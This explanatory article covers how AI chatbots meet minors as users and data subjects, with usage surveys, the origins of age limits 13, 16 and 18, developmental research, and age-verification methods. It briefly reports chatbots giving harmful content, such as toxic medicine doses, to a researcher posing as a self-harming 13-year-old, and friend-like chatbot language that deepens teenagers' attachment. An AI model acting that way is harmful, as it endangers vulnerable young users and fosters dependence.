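# How AI systems should recognise and treat minors, as users and as people in their data

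## Who counts as a minor, and where do AI systems meet them?

A minor is a person under 18, the age at which most countries give people full legal capacity. Minors come into contact with AI systems as users and as people in the data. As users, they type questions into chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and some have long conversations with companion chatbots, which are designed to imitate a friend or partner. They also appear in the photos, videos and posts that developers collect from the internet to build AI systems. Privacy law calls a person whom data is about a "data subject", and a minor can be a company's data subject without ever having used its products.

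### One teenager in both roles

A 14-year-old might ask an AI assistant for help with her chemistry homework and, later that evening, ask it whether a friend is angry with her. She might also appear in a huge image dataset. If her school put a class photo on its public website when she was nine, a crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) could have copied it into the dataset, with the school's name in the caption.

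As a user she has an account, and the company that runs the assistant can ask her age, guess it from what she writes, change how the chatbot answers, or block her. The people who assembled the dataset have none of these options because they never had any contact with her. Probably neither they nor she knows that her photo is in the dataset, and even a perfect age check on the assistant would not affect it.

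The roles also differ in how they change with age. In four years she will be an adult user, and the assistant's operator will no longer owe her whatever it owed her as a minor, but the photo will still show a nine-year-old.

Minors' roles as users and as people in the data overlap whenever a minor uploads something. If a girl sends an AI assistant a picture of herself with two friends, the friends become data subjects of a service that neither of them may have joined. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a survey for eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, found that 20% of the 10- to 17-year-olds who had used an AI assistant or companion had shared photos of themselves or their friends with it, and 12% had shared secrets.

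### How many minors use chatbots

Most children use AI chatbots, at least in the countries with recent surveys. The newest figures are British, from *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) gives the sample and the breakdown. Two American surveys came out in October 2026. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports the survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families on media. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (NPR, 2026) includes findings from the other, by the JED Foundation, a mental health group.

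| Survey | Country | Who answered | Date | Had used a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | UK | 2,004 people aged 8–17, and their parents | August–September 2026 | 81% of internet users, in the past six months |
| Common Sense Media, from the Youth AI Safety Institute | US | 1,211 people aged 9–17, nationally representative | Published October 2026 | 65%, ever, in their free time |
| JED Foundation, from NPR | US | 5,500 school pupils aged 9–17 | Published October 2026 | 90%, ever |
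| Herbert and colleagues | Australia | 1,950 people aged 10–17, from an online panel | February–March 2026 | 78% an assistant, 8% a companion, ever |

The gap between 65% and 90% within one country probably comes from the questions. Common Sense Media asked about free time, which excludes chatbot use in class, while the JED Foundation surveyed pupils in schools. Sources also disagree on the age range for the British figure of 81%. Children of the Digital Age gives it as 8 to 17, but Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives it as 11 to 17. The Australian sample came from a panel of people who had signed up for online research, so it is not a random sample of the population.

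The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, but many children (here, people under 13) use them. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, 36% of American 9-year-olds have used one, as have 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds. About a quarter of those aged 9 to 12 use one at least weekly, compared with 47% of teenagers.

Schoolwork is a leading use in both Britain and the United States. It was reported by 53% of the British users and by 54% of the American teenagers in a survey by Pew Research Center (2026), where only searching for information ranked higher, at 57%. It is much harder to tell how many minors use chatbots for company. Ofcom puts the figure at 9% of users, while the JED Foundation found that nearly two-thirds of pupils use chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when they feel stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. The figures are so far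 apart because they count different uses. A 15-year-old in Texas, for example, told NPR that he had been so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He clearly used it under stress, but it is unclear whether he used it for company.

The Australian survey recorded both which kinds of chatbot minors used and what they used them for. Only 8% of the sample had used a companion chatbot, though the researchers warn that minors may underreport this out of embarrassment or to keep it from their parents. But half of those who had used an ordinary assistant had used it for something personal or social, such as advice on what to do in a situation, questions about their health, or talk about their feelings. So a rule that covers only products sold as companions would miss most of the personal conversations that minors have with AI. None of these surveys can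 show whether the conversations did any harm.

### Where 13, 16 and 18 come from

The age threshold of 13 comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which the US Congress passed in 1998. The rule that implements it took effect in April 2000. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the rule, says its primary goal is to put parents in control of what websites collect from their young children. A service covered by the rule must get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13.

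Ed Markey, the law's sponsor, wanted to require parental consent for users aged 16 and under, but lawmakers compromised on under 13. "It was the best I could do," he said later, as reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The limit concerned data collection and, as NetFamilyNews points out, had nothing to do with children's social development. It still became the minimum age for social networks around the world. Many services found it easier to ban children than to collect consent from their parents, and chatbot companies have mostly done the same. Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Perplexity bar under-13s in their policies, while Google lets them use Gemini through a parent-supervised account.

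Harvard researchers interviewed parents and young people over five years and found that they tended to mistake COPPA's age limit for a safety warning, the Wall Street Journal reported in *How 13 Became the Internet's Age of Adulthood* (2019). COPPA's protections end at 13. "Right now you turn 13, and you're treated like a 35-year-old online," one interviewee told The Markup (2020).

The 16 comes from Article 8 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law adopted in 2016 and applied since 2018. When an online service relies on consent to process personal data, users can consent for themselves from the age of 16, and a parent must agree for anyone younger. Member states may lower the limit to 13. Germany kept 16, France chose 15 and Belgium chose 13, so the 14-year-old can give valid consent in Brussels but not in Berlin. The limits vary because of a political compromise.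 The European Commission proposed 13 in 2012, and in the last weeks of talks in 2015 negotiators raised the age to 16 but let member states set a lower one.

Article 8 is also narrower than people often assume. It matters only when a company relies on consent as its legal ground, and European law recognises other grounds. It doesn't apply to the class photo, because nobody asked for her consent. Australia has since used the age of 16 for a different purpose, banning social media accounts for anyone younger, more out of concern for safety and mental health than for data.

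Eighteen is the age of majority, when a person can sign contracts and vote. Many countries lowered it from 21 around 1970, after arguments about conscription, marriage and voting rights. Lawmakers use the same age in online law when they want to cover teenagers as well as children. The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, a set of 15 standards for online services, covers users under 18.

Nobody chose any of these ages with AI in mind. Congress passed COPPA 24 years before ChatGPT was released, to address websites that collected names and addresses from children. Lawmakers have since written statutes for chatbots, but the older age limits still determine much of what a service must do. As a result, the 14-year-old is too old for COPPA to cover, too young to consent to data processing in much of Europe, and four years short of adulthood in most countries.

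### Actual knowledge, and why it pays not to ask

A service aimed at children has to follow COPPA from the start. A general-audience service, which is how the big chatbots present themselves, has duties only once it has "actual knowledge" that a particular user is under 13. According to the FTC's older guidance for businesses, *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, the operator of a general-audience site need not investigate its visitors' ages, but the duties begin if it asks and learns that a visitor is under 13.

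Suppose a 12-year-old signs up for two chatbots. One asks her age, and she answers truthfully. The company must now either get her parent's consent, which means paying for a consent system, or turn her away and delete the data it has collected. The other chatbot doesn't ask, so its company can keep her as a user and store her conversations without owing her anything under COPPA. Lawyers told reporters that some services avoid asking about age for this reason, according to the Benton Institute's *Where 20 years of child online protection law went wrong*.

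An even simpler trick is to ask users their age in a way that invites a lie. *To Read This, Please Upload Photo ID* (Arroyo, 2026) explains that COPPA lets services rely on the age users declare. A 12-year-old who enters an earlier birth year gives the company a record that she is old enough, and she has good reason to do so because telling the truth would get her excluded. *Laws to Protect Children* (2026), a slide deck on the FTC's website, says children are less likely to look for workarounds when honesty leads to better treatment instead of exclusion.

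Not asking users their age does not fully protect a company. The FTC alleged in 2019 that Google knew of children on YouTube and failed to remove them, and it made similar allegations against TikTok in 2019 and 2024. Some state laws count wilful disregard of a user's age as knowledge. A company that collects personal data to check ages might breach COPPA, since it would be collecting data from children without their parents' consent, but the FTC said in a policy statement in early 2026 that it would not bring cases over that. The agency also confirmed that a general-audience service falls under the rule once it knows a user is a child, so a company that checks ages well still takes on duties that it could avoid by not checking.

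The standard is harder to apply to chatbots than to older websites, because people tell chatbots about themselves. A child who asks for help with "my 4th grade project" has more or less given her age. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), an audit of five popular chatbots, argues that such a remark amounts to actual knowledge. Under FTC guidance, a child's post that mentions her school grade may give a service knowledge, which partly supports the argument but does not settle it. It is unclear whether a company "knows" what a user typed if no employee read it, and the audit calls for the FTC to clarify the point.

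Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code applies to services that minors are "likely to" use, as Ad Law Access' *Cracks in the Privacy Wall Between Kids and Teens* (2021) describes, so a company cannot avoid the code by staying ignorant of a user's age.

COPPA would not have covered the class photo even when the girl was nine, because the law regulates only information that a service collects *from* children. Her school put the photo up, and she had no say in it. Inside Privacy notes that a photo an adult uploads to a general part of a website falls outside the law.

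### Three ways to find out a user's age

Age assurance is the general name for any method of finding out whether a user is above or below a given age. Apart from simply asking, the methods fall into three families:

- Age verification relies on a recorded date of birth, such as the one on a passport or driving licence.
- Age estimation relies on the body, usually a face in a selfie or sometimes a voice.
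- Age inference relies on behaviour: what the user writes, how old the account is, when it is active.

Usage varies. Arroyo, for instance, counts inference as a form of estimation, and some legislators call all of it "age verification".

### What minors are entitled to

Age limits determine when a duty starts, and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child is the usual reference for what a minor is owed. The General Assembly adopted it in 1989, and every UN member state except the United States has ratified it. The Convention defines a child as anyone under 18, unless national law sets an earlier age of majority. It binds governments, so it applies to companies only through national law. The clearest example is the UK code, whose first standard, the best interests of the child, comes from the Convention.

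Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children, so other considerations can still outweigh them. Under Article 5, parents should guide a child in line with her "evolving capacities", loosening their control as her judgement grows. Other articles protect her from violence and exploitation, but she also has a right to seek and receive information (Article 13) and a right to privacy (Article 16). In 2021 the committee that oversees the Convention confirmed that all of this applies online, and it counted AI as part of the digital environment.

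These rights conflict in ordinary conversations. Suppose the 14-year-old asks the assistant about contraception, or what to do about a parent who hits her. A chatbot that refuses to answer leaves her less informed and possibly less safe. Alerting her parents would invade her privacy and, if one of them is hitting her, could put her in danger. But a service that treats her exactly like an adult does nothing to protect her as a child. Even finding out that she is 14 reduces privacy, because the company has to learn something about her and about every adult it checks.

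The Convention doesn't rank these rights against each other. The principle of evolving capacities is the closest it comes to a method for weighing them, but it fits poorly with fixed age limits because nobody's judgement changes overnight at 13 or 18. How much weight a 14-year-old's choices deserve depends partly on what 14-year-olds can do, which is a question for psychology.

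## How do minors differ from adults in judgement and in openness to influence?

Psychologists distinguish "cold" cognition, which is reasoning without hurry or strong feeling, from "hot" cognition, which is deciding while excited, upset, rushed or watched by friends. Comparing two phone contracts at leisure is an example of cold cognition. A 16-year-old may reason roughly as well as an adult when calm but less well than an adult when upset. A teenager can use the same chatbot in both states, for chemistry homework in the afternoon and after a fight with a friend at midnight.

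### Reasoning matures before self-restraint

The main international evidence comes from Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*. They gave the same tests to more than 5,200 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, including China, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. Three tests measured cold cognition: repeating digits backwards, a working-memory task, and producing as many words as possible in a minute. The other four measured what they call psychosocial maturity, roughly the self-control that people need in emotionally charged situations. These were a questionnaire about resisting friends, a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, a card game with some losing decks, and a puzzle in which the researchers timed how long people waited before their first move.

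Scores on the reasoning tests rose steeply from age 10 to about 16 and then flattened in every country except Jordan. Psychosocial maturity rose more slowly and steadily across the whole age range, so the average 18-year-old had not yet reached adult levels. This pattern also varied more between countries. Psychosocial maturity levelled off in the twenties in the United States, peaked in the mid-twenties and then fell in Colombia, and had no significant relation to age in Jordan and Kenya.

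These results are good evidence for a gap between the two abilities, but weaker evidence about what happens in an emotionally charged situation. Participants took the tests with a researcher and no friends present, and one of the four measures was self-reported. The study also compared 14-year-olds with different people aged 25, instead of following the same people as they grew up. Age explained only about 9% of the variation in psychosocial maturity, so many 15-year-olds scored higher than many 25-year-olds.

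The plateau at 16 is also uncertain. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* combines four datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. Executive functions, the mental control skills used to hold back an impulse or switch between tasks, developed fastest between 10 and 15. They reached adult levels at 18 to 20, a few years later than the reasoning scores in the 11-country study. The age of the plateau apparently depends on which tests researchers choose, but in both studies the steepest change came before 16.

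Minors of the same age also differ from one another. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* followed 141 children from ages 11–14 to ages 14–18 and predicted their age from tests of self-control, risky choices and reading emotions. The predictions were typically within ten months of the true age, but boys in advanced puberty scored as less mature than others their age. A boy who looks 17 may therefore have less self-control than a classmate who looks 14.

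### Peer pressure is less simple than its reputation

Experiments have given mixed results on the common assumption that teenagers take more risks when their friends are watching (Defoe, Dubas and colleagues, 2019, *Is the Peer Presence Effect on Heightened Adolescent Risky Decision-Making*). *Explore with Me* reports that adolescents took fewer risks when a peer observed them.

*Adolescent and adult risk-taking in virtual social contexts* (Haddad, Harrison and colleagues, 2014) reports a small experiment that compared minors with adults directly. In it, 40 people aged 11 to 18 and 28 adults played a gambling game in private, while invented online peers watched, and after those peers had given them advice. On the riskiest gambles, the younger group gambled more than the adults when watched, and they tended to resist advice to play safe. But the adults were more likely than the younger group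 to follow advice to take the risk. So neither group was more open to influence in every respect. Advice is arguably closer than an audience to what a chatbot supplies.

### When the pressure comes from a machine

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors had all given the same obviously wrong answer. People went along with the group about a third of the time. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with three small humanoid robots in place of the actors.

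Sixty adults first did the task, a third of them alone, a third with human actors and a third with the robots. The adults gave in to the humans but not to the robots. Then 43 children aged 7 to 9 did the task either alone or with the robots. When the robots were wrong, the children with them made more mistakes than those working alone, and 74% of those mistakes repeated the robots' answer. When the robots were right, the children with them did no worse, so distraction alone does not explain the mistakes.

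Because the researchers assigned participants to groups at random, the experiment shows that the robots caused the children's extra mistakes. It doesn't show whether robots sway children more than human peers do, since no group of children was tested with human peers. The children may also have been deferring to the adult experimenter, who treated the robots as participants. Nobody aged 10 to 17 took part, so the study doesn't show at what age children start to resist the robots' influence.

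Adults sometimes conform to machines too. In *Moral conformity in a digital world*, people judging others' moral character conformed to avatars supposedly run by AI, though less than to real humans (0.26 against 0.43 on the study's scale).

Two experiments cover the missing ages, though neither included adults. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026), 22 secondary school students solved a geometry problem with a robot that argued for a wrong answer. All of them had already produced evidence for the right answer, yet 14 switched to the robot's, three at once and eleven after a debate. Students who used chatbots more often seemed to resist less, but the researchers treat that as a hypothesis for future work, which is appropriate for so small a sample. Adults might have given in to a fluent opponent at least as often.

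The other experiment, reported in *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2023), had 113 people with an average age of about 17 play a game in which each pump of a virtual balloon earns points until the balloon bursts. An on-screen character either urged them on or told them to be careful. Players pumped about a tenth less when warned than when they played alone, but no more when encouraged. Di Dio and colleagues modelled their study on an earlier experiment with undergraduates, in which a robot's encouragement did increase risk-taking. If anything, the undergraduates were more easily encouraged to take risks than the 17-year-olds, although the two set-ups differed.

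These experiments give more reason to worry about young children than about older teenagers. They also suggest that a machine's influence can be protective, though the evidence for this comes from a balloon game.

### Believing that the machine cares

A chatbot might influence a minor more if she thinks it has feelings. Children's ideas about this change early. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, showed 287 children aged 6 to 9 identical-looking robots and told them that some could perceive and think, others had emotions, and others had bodily functions. Between the ages of 7 and 8, children began to rate the robots differently, and the differences grew with age. For factual questions, the children trusted the thinking robot over the emotional one. So even quite young children don't trust every machine equally. But the researchers told them what each robot could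 do, whereas a child talking to Alexa or a chatbot has to work it out from how it talks.

The University of Cambridge's *AI Chatbots have shown they have an ‘empathy gap’* describes Cambridge researcher Nomisha Kurian's view that chatbots can fail to respond properly to a child's needs and feelings, and that children are likely to miss this. A chatbot can produce "I care about you" without caring about anyone. Kurian thinks chatbots could still help children a great deal if developers designed them for children. Her "empathy gap" is an argument about design and doesn't measure how often children are fooled.

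Adults can also mistake chatbots for people. *Teens, Tech, and Talk* mentions an online guessing game with 1.5 million players, in which 40% thought they were chatting with a human when it was a chatbot.

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) is the most direct experiment on how caring language affects minors. The researchers recruited 284 American parents, each with a child aged 11 to 15, and showed them two short conversations. In both, a student complains that classmates ignored her ideas in a group project, and a chatbot encourages her to talk to them. One chatbot sounds like a friend, saying that it cares and will always be there to listen. The other is kind but plainly artificial, and mentions that AI has no feelings. The conversations were about the same length, and everyone read both in random order.

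Two-thirds of the young people (67%) preferred the friend-like chatbot, and only 14% preferred the artificial one. They also rated both on scales from 1 to 5:

| Rating by 11- to 15-year-olds | Friend-like | Plainly artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeable | 4.39 | 3.78 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The effect on closeness is by far the clearest statistically. The experiment can't rule out that a plainly artificial style makes a chatbot seem slightly less helpful to young people. Kim and colleagues conclude that the young people found the two chatbots about equally helpful, because the difference fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.082). But that difference is larger than the one in trust, which they count as a real effect.

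Because the researchers controlled the wording, the experiment shows that friendly language causes young people to feel closer to a chatbot, at least when they read somebody else's conversation with it. The study does not show that minors are more susceptible than adults, because the researchers analysed only the young people's ratings. Although 53% of the parents preferred the friend-like chatbot, they were choosing for their child.

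Young people who preferred the friend-like chatbot had worse family relationships than those who preferred the artificial one (46.6 against 51.9, on a scale where 50 is typical) and more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9). This part of the study is correlational, so it doesn't show what causes what. Anxious teenagers may seek warmth from chatbots, or something else may cause both the anxiety and the preference.

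Age made little difference within the group. Younger participants trusted the friend-like chatbot slightly more, but they didn't see it as more human. The difference in trust roughly fits research reported in Live Science's *How AI companions are changing teenagers' behavior in surprising and sinister ways*, which found that 13- and 14-year-olds were more likely than older teenagers to trust AI companions.

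### What minors understand about data and persuasion

Minors generally understand that chatbots carry risks. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compares posts about AI companions on Reddit forums for parents and for teenagers, and concludes that teenagers are no less aware of the risks than parents are and raise some that parents miss. Kim and colleagues reviewed comments in which some young people worried about manipulation and hidden agendas, and some were unsure whether AI has real feelings.

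A person can know that a chatbot might mislead them and still not know when to believe it. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers had 10- to 18-year-olds build their own chatbots and explain what made them trustworthy. Some called a chatbot trustworthy because it did what they had built it to do, even if they had deliberately built it to give wrong answers. That test makes sense for a tool, but it is a poor guide to whether a chatbot's answers are true. The younger and older groups worked in different settings with different lessons, so the study can't show whether this way of thinking fades with age.

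There is much less evidence about privacy. None of these experiments tested whether minors know that a company may store their conversations, let employees read them or train a new model on them. Surveys of behaviour can't show this either. The young Australians in the eSafety survey who shared photos with a chatbot may have understood the risk and accepted it, or they may not have thought about it, as plenty of adults don't. Deciding what to share is in principle a cold task that a 16-year-old should manage about as well as an adult. But people often tell chatbots secrets when they're upset, and nobody has shown how well minors weigh their privacy in that state.

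### Dependence and distress

Some teenagers say they have lost control of their chatbot use. Drexel University (2026) describes a study in which teenagers worried that their attachment to companion chatbots was becoming unhealthy and affecting their lives offline. According to The Brighter Side's *Rising dependence on AI chatbots sparks concern among teens*, the researchers read 318 Reddit posts by users of the companion app Character.AI who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many described a habit that began with boredom or loneliness and later harmed their sleep, schoolwork and friendships.

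The posts show that this happens, but not how often, because people with a problem are much more likely to post. Another analysis of Reddit discussions, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), also found concern about overreliance. It also describes teenagers using companions to confide, explore their identity and rehearse difficult conversations, and a teenager who does these things could easily come to rely on a companion too much.

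Psychologists disagree about what to call people's bonds with chatbots. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that a review of 12 studies found that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but did not find enough evidence to show true attachment or a distinct addiction. A teenager who can't sleep because of a chatbot has a problem whatever it is called, but the label matters to anyone counting cases.

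Following the same users over time gives somewhat better evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. But participants were not assigned to use a companion, so people whose lives were already getting worse may have turned to chatbots more. Also, 63% of the sample was missing from the second survey, so the people who stayed may not be typical.

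Randomised trials can settle what causes what, but the main ones were not studies of minors:

- Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text or voice, for personal or impersonal conversations, over four weeks. They detected no significant effect of these differences on loneliness, time spent with other people, or dependence.
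- Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely and spent more time with other people. Most participants had used AI mainly to get work done, so the effect did not depend on treating a chatbot as a friend.

The second result is worrying if it also holds for teenagers, who might otherwise have asked a classmate for homework help. It might not, since teenagers see their classmates every day whether or not they need help. A similar trial with 16-year-olds would be feasible and more useful than another survey.

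The biggest worry is how growing up with chatbots affects social development, which no trial has tested. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026) argues in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* that teenagers learn how to treat people partly through friction. When a friend unexpectedly takes offence at a joke, for example, the surprise makes the teenager change her behaviour. A chatbot that is always available and usually agrees with her offers few such surprises, so she may learn less if it replaces enough of her time with friends. Researchers writing in The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health share the concern but also see potential benefits for emotional development, according to Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026).

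The mechanism is plausible, but Neugnot-Cerioli built the case from developmental research and consultations with experts, not from long-term data on chatbot users. Such data can't exist yet, because someone who first tried ChatGPT at 13, when OpenAI released it in late 2022, is now only about 17. The argument also depends on what the chatbot replaces, since taking time from friends is a loss but taking it from scrolling alone through videos may not be.

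### What minors lose if they can't ask alone

The research that justifies protecting teenagers also justifies trusting them with some decisions. If a 16-year-old reasons about as well as an adult when calm, she can read about contraception, compare acne treatments or work out whether her employer is underpaying her. Making her ask a parent first would barely improve her judgement and might stop her from seeking help.

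Mental health is the hardest case because the need is great and the situation is often emotionally charged. Around four in ten American teenagers who had an episode of major depression in the past year received no mental health services, according to *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. Adolescents have long looked for mental health information online, partly because it is free and anonymous. Requiring a parent's permission removes that anonymity, which may matter most to teenagers whose parents are the source of their distress.

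The best figures on how many minors use chatbots for mental health support come from a survey of 24,132 students in English schools, mostly aged 11 to 18, reported in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026). Only 2.7%, or 662 students, had used a general chatbot for this purpose in the past year, and 92.1% of those had also found help elsewhere. That leaves about 50 students whose only support was a chatbot. More than half of the users who rated the support found it helpful, and 13% found it unhelpful, but 63% of users still wanted more support.

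The true numbers are probably higher now. The students answered in early 2025, mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, and nearly 8,000 others stopped before they reached the question. But even if the 50 students are few, they matter because they have the most to lose from a ban.

How much teenagers would lose without chatbots depends on how good the chatbots' help is. A meta-analysis, *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, found that chatbots reduced depression, anxiety and stress among adolescents and young adults by small to moderate amounts. Those results come from trials of chatbots as health treatments, and may not apply to a companion app or to ChatGPT. General chatbots can respond badly in a crisis. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes a test in which researchers posed as a 13-year-old who was harming herself, and 44% of the chatbot's responses contained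 harmful content, such as toxic doses of common medicines. It also notes that newer models respond much better to direct statements about suicide. Harmful answers like these are a stronger reason to improve chatbots than to keep teenagers away from one that answers well.

Teenagers have noticed that the debate is mostly about keeping them out. EducationHQ reports that those who spoke to the Arizona State researchers said current approaches such as age verification don't work and don't reflect their needs.

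### One age limit or several

Based on their data, Icenogle and colleagues recommend a legal age of 16 for decisions that people can make without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion, and 18 or older for decisions where those things may cloud their judgement. They add that science should inform legal age limits but not dictate them.

For chatbots, this would mean letting a 16-year-old look up health information and choose her own privacy settings, while keeping stronger protections until 18 against romantic role-play or emotional pressure to keep chatting. The evidence for giving 16-year-olds this independence is fairly good. The case for keeping the protections until 18 rests on studies of self-control in general and one experiment with written conversations, so it is mainly a precaution.

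A cutoff at 13 has the least support. No study described above found a sudden change at that age. In the largest dataset on executive function, 13 falls in the middle of the fastest period of growth, so a 13-year-old and a 15-year-old may differ more than a 16-year-old and an 18-year-old do. Treating everyone from 13 to 17 alike therefore either restricts the oldest too much or protects the youngest too little. The findings of Vollmer and colleagues provide a better case for special care with children under 10, but their study used robots in a classroom.

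Graded limits require services to check for more ages, and it is harder to tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old than a child from an adult. Even a perfect age check would only roughly identify who needs protecting. In the study by Kim and colleagues, anxiety and family trouble were linked to a preference for the friend-like chatbot, while age made little difference to how human it seemed. A lonely 19-year-old may be at more risk than a contented 15-year-old, but an age limit set between their ages would protect only the 15-year-old.

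Age bands would work better if companies also changed the conditions under which minors decide. Suppose a chatbot asks a 16-year-old for permission to train on her conversations while she is telling it about a break-up. The decision calls for calm thought, but she is upset, and her ability to reason like an adult may not help her much. If the company asks the next morning, on a settings page, with no deadline and an easy way to change her mind, she will be deciding in conditions much closer to those in which people her age did as well as adults.

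## How can a service check a user's age, and how often is the check wrong?

A company that wants its chatbot to treat a 14-year-old differently from an adult first has to find out that she is 14, or at least that she is under 18. Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper (2026), in *Age Assurance Online*, compared the main ways of doing this for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies technology policy. They used four criteria:

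- Accuracy: how often the method gets the age right when the user is honest.
- Availability: whether people who are old enough can actually complete the check.
- Privacy: what users have to reveal, and to whom.
- Resistance to circumvention: how hard it is for a minor to get round the check.

No method does well on all four, so they recommend that services offer several and let users choose. The European Commission's guidelines for online platforms add the criterion that a method should work equally well for different groups of people, which matters a lot for face checks.

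An age check can wrongly pass someone below the age limit or wrongly refuse someone above it. How bad a mistake is depends on what the service does with the result. A gambling site that takes a 30-year-old for 17 shuts her out. A chatbot that makes the same mistake might only give her the more cautious settings it uses for teenagers until she proves her age. Rescorla and colleagues call the chatbot's approach "safer defaults" and point out that minors have less reason to cheat if the defaults don't spoil the service for them.

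### Asking the user, or looking her up

The simplest method is self-declaration: the user enters a date of birth or ticks a box. Anyone can do this and it reveals very little about them, but it stops only children who tell the truth. British law doesn't accept it for pornography sites. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) lists the methods Britain accepts instead: digital identity checks, payment cards, face estimation, checks with a mobile network, and digital identity wallets.

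Card and phone checks rely on records that another company holds. The user gives a card number, or a name, email address or phone number, and an age verification provider (a company that checks age for the service) looks for a matching adult. A credit card counts as evidence of age because banks normally open credit accounts only for adults.

Checks that rely on credit cards or phone contracts can be wrong because the record may describe someone other than the user. If a father pays for his daughter's phone, the network's records may show a 45-year-old customer. A girl can also pass a card check with her mother's card. These checks exclude adults who have no credit card or phone contract in their own name. They are nearly useless for age limits below 18, since a 16-year-old and a 12-year-old both lack a credit card.

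### Identity documents

A passport or driving licence is the most accurate evidence of age. The user photographs the document, and many providers also ask for a selfie to compare with the photo on it. Without that comparison, a user could pass the check with someone else's passport.

The main problem is that many people have no government identity document, which Rescorla and colleagues note is especially true of minors. The other problem is that the provider learns who the user is and which service she wants to use, and she has to trust a company she may never have heard of to keep this private.

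A document check at sign-up also doesn't show who uses the account a month later. For the most harmful material, such as hardcore pornography, German law requires a site to identify the user reliably and then authenticate her again at each visit, according to Lueks and colleagues. Repeated authentication addresses this problem, but it would be a lot to ask of someone who opens a chatbot ten times a day.

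### Asking a parent

A service can also ask a parent to confirm a child's age. Rescorla and colleagues think this will often be the most practical option for age limits below 18, because a parent knows the child's age and is more likely to have documents.

A service that asks a parent to confirm a child's age has difficulty knowing who the parent is. It can verify that someone claiming to be the child's mother is over 18, but an 18-year-old friend could make the same claim. Verifying the relationship would take records about both people, which makes it hard to protect the privacy of either. Some parents will also vouch for a false age because they want their child to have the service.

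Parental confirmation also wrongly shuts out teenagers whose parent can't or won't take part, or is the person they need help with.

### Letting the phone pass on the age

A phone could check its user's age once, so that each app doesn't have to. The user's age is entered into the operating system during setup, and the system then sends each app the user's age bracket. California's Digital Age Assurance Act will require operating-system providers to supply these signals by 2027, and Texas requires app stores to verify ages and get parental consent (Ma, Dumaru and colleagues, 2026, *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*).

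With this approach, the 14-year-old wouldn't have to send a selfie or a document to every company whose app she tries, and each app would learn only her age bracket. Rescorla and colleagues count systems that check age on the device among the most private designs.

But a signal can't be more accurate than the evidence behind it. Ma and colleagues found that the same claim, such as "over 13", can come from a government document or from a birth date the user typed in. An app that receives only the claim can't tell which. If the operating system accepts whatever date the owner enters, the signal is still self-declaration, made to the phone instead of the app. This could still be an improvement for young children, because a parent often sets up a nine-year-old's tablet and has no particular reason to lie. It would help much less with a 15-year-old who sets up her own phone.

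Shared devices also cause errors. A family tablet that belongs to the mother will identify every user as an adult. The approach also works better on phones than on desktop computers, where people can install software from anywhere, and many students do their homework on laptops.

### Estimating age from a face

Face estimation needs only a camera. The user takes a selfie, and a model trained on photos of people of known age estimates the user's age. The service, or a provider it hires, compares the estimate with the age limit and is then supposed to delete the picture. Some systems do all of this on the user's phone, so the picture never leaves it.

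Facial age estimation uses one picture and doesn't need to identify the person, whereas face recognition compares two pictures to find out whether they show the same person. A few companies estimate age from a voice or hand movements, but those methods are less mature. Age inference relies on a user's behaviour, so it can't give an answer when a new user first arrives and works better as a later check.

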